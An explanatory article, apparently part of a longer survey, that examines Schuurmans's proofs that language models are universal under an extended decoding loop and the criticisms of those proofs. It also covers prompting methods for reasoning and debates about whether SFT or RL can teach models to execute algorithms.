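Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a much simpler system, a 4-gram model that predicts each symbol from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine under extended decoding. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses n-gram models as an example of systems that can't carry out every computation, since one with a fixed $n$ can't add two integers of arbitrary length. These claims can both be true because they assume different decoding loops. In the ordinary loop the model uses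 only the last few symbols, while in the extended loop it keeps going back through the whole string.

The codebook raises a similar problem. Although the untrained network is frozen, the encoder and decoder learn from all 1,857 rules at every update. Including one for halting, there are 250 codes of 64 numbers each, or 16,000 numbers, which is probably enough to store the whole table. But the encoder handles one symbol at a time, so it can't look up the answer for a pair, and the frozen network has to combine the two codes correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a random network is a rich enough function for a trained codebook to exploit. This is a weaker result than readers might expect from the phrase "capable of universal computation before training", since neither the network nor the codebook can run the machine alone.

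The most direct published criticism concerns the loop. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the program that decides which text the model sees matters more than the model. They call this program the context manager, and compared what a fixed model can compute with different ones:

| How the system handles text beyond the window | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | No more than a finite automaton |
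| Reads from the front and appends one symbol per step | The same as a linear bounded automaton |
| Reads from the front and appends one or two symbols per step | The same as a Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an external memory | The same as a Turing machine |

The first row matters in practice because coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that summarizes earlier text. But many assistants can also run programs, and Cui and colleagues point out that any system that can run Python is universal, whatever model it contains.

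Schuurmans and his co-authors partly answer this by pointing out that their loop is the same as ordinary decoding whenever the input fits in the window, and that models already use a special token to signal that they have finished. Lewandowski and colleagues add that the loop needs no memory beyond the string itself. But in the simulations the window holds only two symbols of the string at a time, so the input never fits and the loop always differs from ordinary decoding. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the procedure might seem "peculiar", because the model learned to predict the symbol after its window rather than one at the far end of the string.

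None of this refutes the theorems. Cui and colleagues credit the 2023 and 2024 papers with keeping the model fixed, which most universality proofs don't do. The dispute is about whether the model alone or the whole system is universal, and "a language model with this decoding loop is universal" seems the more accurate description.

### Speed and errors

The 2024 construction is very slow. In a string of 100 symbols, moving the head marker one place left takes 99 steps, but moving it one place right takes 980,201. Each step is a separate call to the model with the rule table in the prompt, so at one call per second, a single right move would take more than 11 days.

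The proofs assume that no call to the model goes wrong. This is reasonable in theory, because the model is deterministic and Schuurmans and his coauthors checked every rule. A real system might not be perfectly repeatable. If one call in a million failed at random, a single move to the right would finish without an error only about 38% of the time, and ten in a row would succeed about once in 18,000 attempts.

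Most of this overhead comes from the particular construction. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, note that in earlier proofs for transformers of fixed size and precision, the number of written steps per machine step grew at least in proportion to the number of memory cells the machine uses. They considered even that impractical and reduced it. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a family of designs that need about $s^{1/k}$ written steps per machine step for a machine using $s$ cells, where a larger $k$ requires a larger network. With 100 cells and $k=2$, that is about 10 steps, ignoring constant factors. However, these results use networks with specially designed weights, whereas Schuurmans wanted to prove something about existing models.

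### Other theories of chain of thought

Most related proofs concern whether some transformer could be universal if it wrote out a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. Many assume that the context window or numerical precision grows with the problem. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a family of ever larger models and don't show that any one of them is universal.

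Later work has relaxed these assumptions. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a single transformer with fixed weights and fixed precision can run any program if its window is long enough. The window has to grow with the memory the program uses, but not with its running time. This can allow a much shorter window, because a program can run for billions of steps in little memory.

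*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Schuurmans's conclusion. It proves that a single transformer with finite precision isn't universal, even with chain of thought, because it can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length. Rounding makes its position signals repeat and turns some very small attention weights into zero. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. Changing one token in an input of length $n$ changes the final output by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so the model's confidence in its answer falls as the input grows.

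The two results are compatible because Qiao and colleagues give the transformer the whole input at once, while in Schuurmans's proofs the model receives only a fixed prompt and two symbols, however long the string is. Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent with a memory and simple tools is universal, and the agent's design is similar to that of the 2023 system.

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They call comparing language models with ordinary Turing machines a "category error", because a language model defines a probability distribution over texts. They compare it with a probabilistic Turing machine instead, and show that the two can represent the same distributions if the model has unbounded precision. Schuurmans avoids the problem by using greedy decoding,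 so his theorems don't cover a chatbot that samples its replies at random.

### What universality implies about failures

Lewandowski and colleagues use their result to answer sceptics who say that language models can't plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes. The researchers argue that if a computer can do these things, so can a universal language model, and that its failures come from the prompt rather than an inherent limit. This follows only for a model running in the extended loop. Even there, universality guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but not that anyone can find it. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt might be a long sequence with little structure, and that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice.

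The argument also doesn't address many of the sceptics' claims. Guerzhoy classified well-known arguments against language models and found that a surprisingly large number are about learnability. A network may be able to represent a skill but unable to learn it from a feasible amount of data. A proof that supplies the rules in a prompt or fits them into a codebook can't settle whether a network could learn them from data.

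Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, also describe transformers as programmable computers, but they treat gradient descent as the programmer and the weights as where it stores the program. On that account, a model that can add two numbers when asked has learned a procedure for addition during training, whereas an untrained network would need someone to supply one. Lewandowski and colleagues count this difference as programmability, so their claim that training adds "only" programmability is less dismissive of training than it first appears.

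## Getting language models to reason: prompting and training

If training mainly makes a language model easier to program, the practical question is which prompts and training methods do this best. In 2022 Schuurmans co-wrote three Google papers on prompting, and in talks in 2025 and 2026 he argued that the usual training methods can't make a model execute algorithms reliably.

### Three ways to prompt for reasoning

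All three prompting methods get the model to write out intermediate steps. Suppose a shop has 40 pens, sells 3 boxes of 6 and then buys 10 more. How many pens does it have?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model writes out its own steps in the same way. For a problem about a shop's pens, for example, it writes that the shop sold 3 × 6 = 18 pens, had 40 − 18 = 22 left and ended with 22 + 10 = 32. Eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

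Self-consistency samples several chains at random and takes the most common answer. Suppose five attempts at the pen problem give 32, 32, 47, 32 and 12. The 47 comes from subtracting 3 pens instead of 18, and the 12 from subtracting the last 10 instead of adding them. Different mistakes tend to give different answers, so the correct answer is often the most common. Google Research lists a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, but only 3.9 on ARC-challenge, a set of science questions.

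Least-to-most prompting first has the model split the problem into easier questions, such as "How many pens did the shop sell?" and "How many were left?" The model then answers them in order, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next question. The method helps most when the test problems are longer than the examples. On SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, it reached at least 99% accuracy, compared with 16% for chain of thought.

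Schuurmans was not the lead author of any of these papers. ML Anthology's *Schuurmans, Dale* lists him as third of nine authors on the chain-of-thought paper, third of eight on the self-consistency paper and seventh of eleven on the least-to-most prompting paper.

Training has since made the worked examples mostly unnecessary. Developers of reasoning models reward a model for correct final answers, and it learns to write long chains of thought unprompted. Lewandowski and colleagues describe this as an automatic search for better prompts, so users don't have to find them themselves.

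### A fixed amount of work per token

In the abstract of his talk at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Schuurmans wrote that post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, "faces severe computational limits". He added that accounting for those limits can improve the results. He had spoken at a machine learning workshop that July under almost the same title, *Large Language Models and Computation* (2025). The fullest account of the argument is IMSI's summary of his spring 2026 talk.

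His main example was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network by repeatedly extending the shortest route found so far. A language model can explain the algorithm fluently, but Schuurmans argued that if it has to carry out every step itself, it must go wrong once the network is large enough.

His reason was that a model does a fixed amount of work for each token. (Strictly, a longer text needs more arithmetic per pass, but it goes through the same number of layers, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow.) But finding the best first move takes more work on a larger graph. In a maze with two doors, only one of which leads to the exit, choosing the right door means tracing the paths behind it, which might be 10 junctions long or 10,000.

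Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, runs into this limit if the examples list only the moves. The model then has to name the first door before writing down any of the search. Schuurmans argued that a model trained this way learns to produce moves that look plausible instead of the best ones.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) shows a similar failure in a small, controlled test of whether networks can tell if one point in a graph is reachable from another. Information can pass only between neighbouring points at each step, so it travels at most $k$ links in $k$ steps. No version did better than chance on paths of 12 links, even with enough steps to cover them. When training also rewarded correct guesses at earlier steps, the networks probably learned shortcuts, such as guessing from how densely connected the graph was. These networks also failed on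 paths of 10 links, which other versions could solve.

### Demonstrations in and out of order

Schuurmans's own evidence comes from problems in propositional logic. Given the rules "if it rains, the road is wet" and "if the road is wet, it is slippery", deciding whether rain makes the road slippery means looking for a path from "rain" to "slippery" in a graph of the rules. Models reached about 90% accuracy with demonstrations that followed the order the computation requires, but fell to chance when the steps were scrambled, although every step was still correct. A scrambled demonstration might state that the road is slippery before establishing that it is wet, so the model has to work out the missing part in one pass.

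IMSI doesn't name the model or give the number of problems or the size of the graphs, and Schuurmans doesn't seem to have published the experiment as a paper. So it's hard to tell how far the result generalizes.

Other studies suggest that order matters more for producing a chain of thought than for reading one. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of finished chains barely changed how accurately models read the answer from them. For two large models, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, didn't change at all. This is consistent with Schuurmans's work, because a finished chain already contains the results of the computation.

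*Reasoning Core* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with his view. It compares training on answers alone with training on correct step-by-step records of algorithms, including Dijkstra's. Training on the records consistently led to worse results on a general reasoning benchmark and on predicting web text, even when the records were shortened. However, the comparison measures how well the training carries over to other tasks, whereas Schuurmans asked whether a model can learn the algorithm itself.

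Language models can also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 98.3% of problems that needed 15 operations ended with both a correct answer and valid steps. At 23 operations the share was 39.7%, and almost a third of the correct answers came with invalid steps. Training on clean steps still improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but a model trained this way may only partly follow the procedure.

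### Why more randomness may not help

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of gaps in the demonstrations, because the model learns from reasoning chains it wrote itself. Schuurmans accepts that this explains real gains on reasoning benchmarks, but he objects that policy gradient methods settle on a deterministic policy and that the expected time to find the best one has no upper bound. His earlier theorems for much simpler problems also allow very long delays.

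Accuracy often rises, levels off and then collapses. Schuurmans thinks the usual diagnosis, that the model has become too predictable and stopped exploring, is wrong. Engineers who accept it try to restore variety, but if most of the policy's probability has drifted away from correct solutions, adding randomness spreads the attempts more widely without moving them towards those solutions.

Suppose a solution needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the model picks the right option 10% of the time. The most random policy would choose either option with equal probability, and it would still find the solution only about once in a million attempts. A policy that picked the right option 90% of the time would find it in 12% of attempts.

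His criticism covers both PPO, which limits the size of each update, and the newer GRPO, although neither works mainly by adding randomness. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. In the other groups, every reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

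Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this kind of drift in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. When they trained small models on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when each had 256 attempts. Learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely, and where correct solutions were rare, training could reinforce a confident wrong answer. Neither PPO's limit on updates nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this. Concentrating training on problems with a low chance of success, while preserving the model's earlier behaviour, worked better.

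On the other hand, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared models trained to write chains of different lengths. Among the longest, the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell, while the most common answer was correct on more and more problems. The errors came from answers scattering around this correct centre, which self-consistency could partly fix. The study compared different models after equal amounts of training, so it doesn't rule out Schuurmans's explanation for a collapse within one training run, but it shows that a drop in accuracy isn't enough to diagnose drift.

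Schuurmans also rejects the main alternative, training the model with estimates of how promising each partial solution is. Making such an estimate can require solving the rest of the problem, and the work needed grows faster than the size of what remains. An estimate made in one pass will therefore often be wrong, and can be based on future choices that no available policy would make, much as in delusional bias. This argument seems right for exact values, but a rough estimate might still be useful. A training program can also avoid the one-pass limit by completing the partial solution several times and counting the successes, though this takes more computation.

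### Does reinforcement learning extend what models can solve?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which Schuurmans co-wrote, supports the part of his argument that favours reinforcement learning. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on an arithmetic card game and on visual navigation, then changes the rules or the images. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new versions, while supervised fine-tuning tended to make it memorize the training rules. But the model needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to make the format of its answers stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

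Part of the gap in generalization between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may come from the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also cites evidence that fairly small models can learn to reason better from supervised training on a stronger model's answers than from reinforcement learning.

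He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested algorithm execution more closely in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They had models insert and delete items in data structures, trained them on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Models trained on supervised examples, which were correct, ordered records of each operation, still did much worse on longer problems, so correct order isn't sufficient. Reinforcement learning did better, but its accuracy also fell with length, and practising single operations didn't reliably teach a model to carry out a sequence. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without error in only 74% of attempts, and 300 steps in 5%.

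Reinforcement learning also performed better in Schuurmans's work on alignment methods. Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, and usually train these judges to pick one winner even when people disagree. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, instead trained judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. One version receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers answer B, and $y$ is 1 if the sampled person does and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, the average reward is 0.79 when the judge reports 0.7 and 0.70 when it reports 1. Each training method used 50,000 labels. In one model, reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons gave a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for supervised training on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. The training labels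 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the main results don't show that the judges match the spread of real human opinion. In a separate test, one judge agreed with human annotators 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can outperform supervised fine-tuning without teaching a model to solve new problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or answering correctly more consistently. Problems the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of those successes held up.

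Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. Training had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The substituted tokens had a large effect, making the answers almost twice as long, but the original model could evidently write most of a good solution itself.

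Both studies make it seem likely that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has, but they don't show that it can do no more than that. Yang's largest model had 32 billion parameters, all 20 models started from ones that could already reason, and Yang notes that other researchers found longer training did expand the set of solvable problems. By late 2026, the leading reasoning models were proving long-open theorems and rewriting very large programs. Those results make it hard to accept the broad claim, as IMSI puts it, that reinforcement learning is "largely being applied in ways that cannot work". They have less bearing on the narrower claim about executing algorithms, because those systems can run programs, check the results and try again. A model that writes a short program for Dijkstra's algorithm and runs it can handle a huge network without carrying out the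 steps itself.

### Two tentative remedies

Schuurmans offered two ideas for closing the gap but described neither as a solution. One is to have models reuse memory. An algorithm is a short description that handles infinitely many cases, and a conventional program typically does this by overwriting a limited set of stored values. Dijkstra's algorithm on 100 towns, for example, needs only one table of 100 distances. A chain of thought that writes out the whole table after each of 100 steps produces 10,000 entries, and the model has to find the latest ones among the old copies.

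His other idea is to penalize redundancy instead of length. The penalty would measure how much longer a chain of thought is than its shortest compressed equivalent, so it would penalize repeating the same check, even in a short chain, but not a long series of necessary steps. But it is hard to decide what counts as equivalent. Every step of Dijkstra's algorithm follows from the program and the map, so a good enough compressor could reduce a flawless run to just the program and the map. The penalty would then discourage the correct execution Schuurmans wants, unless it treated the steps a model needs to write as necessary.

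Ayoub, Asadi, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025) penalize long reasoning in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. They proved that, for a finite set of policies, a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 selects the most accurate policy, breaking ties in favor of the one with the shortest reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

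The choice of $\gamma$ can change which policy training favours. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time using 200 tokens, and another is right 80% of the time using 50. With $\gamma = 0.999$, their average rewards are 0.74 and 0.76, so training favours the less accurate policy. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, they are 0.88 and 0.80, so training favours the more accurate one.

In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its 91% accuracy on GSM8K while its answers shrank from 218 to 170 tokens on average. Accuracy rose on some tests, such as the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 14.0% to 19.3% with about a third fewer tokens. But that test has only 30 problems, and Phi-4's accuracy fell slightly on another benchmark. Ayoub and colleagues left open whether shorter reasoning generalizes better, and suggested using long chains to discover a strategy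 before compressing them. Their results show that many tokens are unnecessary, which fits Schuurmans's concern about redundancy, but the experiments didn't test whether removing those tokens helps a model execute algorithms on larger problems.

### What a prompt can do and what training delivers

According to IMSI, Schuurmans argued in his talk that some limits are fundamental. This seems to conflict with his 2026 universality paper, in which Lewandowski and colleagues blamed failures on the prompt rather than on inherent limits.

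The paper and the talk mostly don't conflict, because they make different assumptions. The paper is about what a model could do with the right prompt, the extended decoding loop and as many steps as it needs. The limits in the talk apply to a single pass, or to what training is likely to find. A model may be unable to name the right door in one pass but find it easily after writing out a search, and a particular training run may still be unlikely to teach it to write that search.

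The claim that a model must eventually go wrong when executing Dijkstra's algorithm on large enough graphs still conflicts with the universality proof. The proof implies that a suitable prompt can prevent such errors, at least in the extended loop with perfectly repeatable calls. The claim therefore holds only for models used in the ordinary way. For those models, the practical question is how fast errors accumulate as problems grow, and better training could still change that a great deal.
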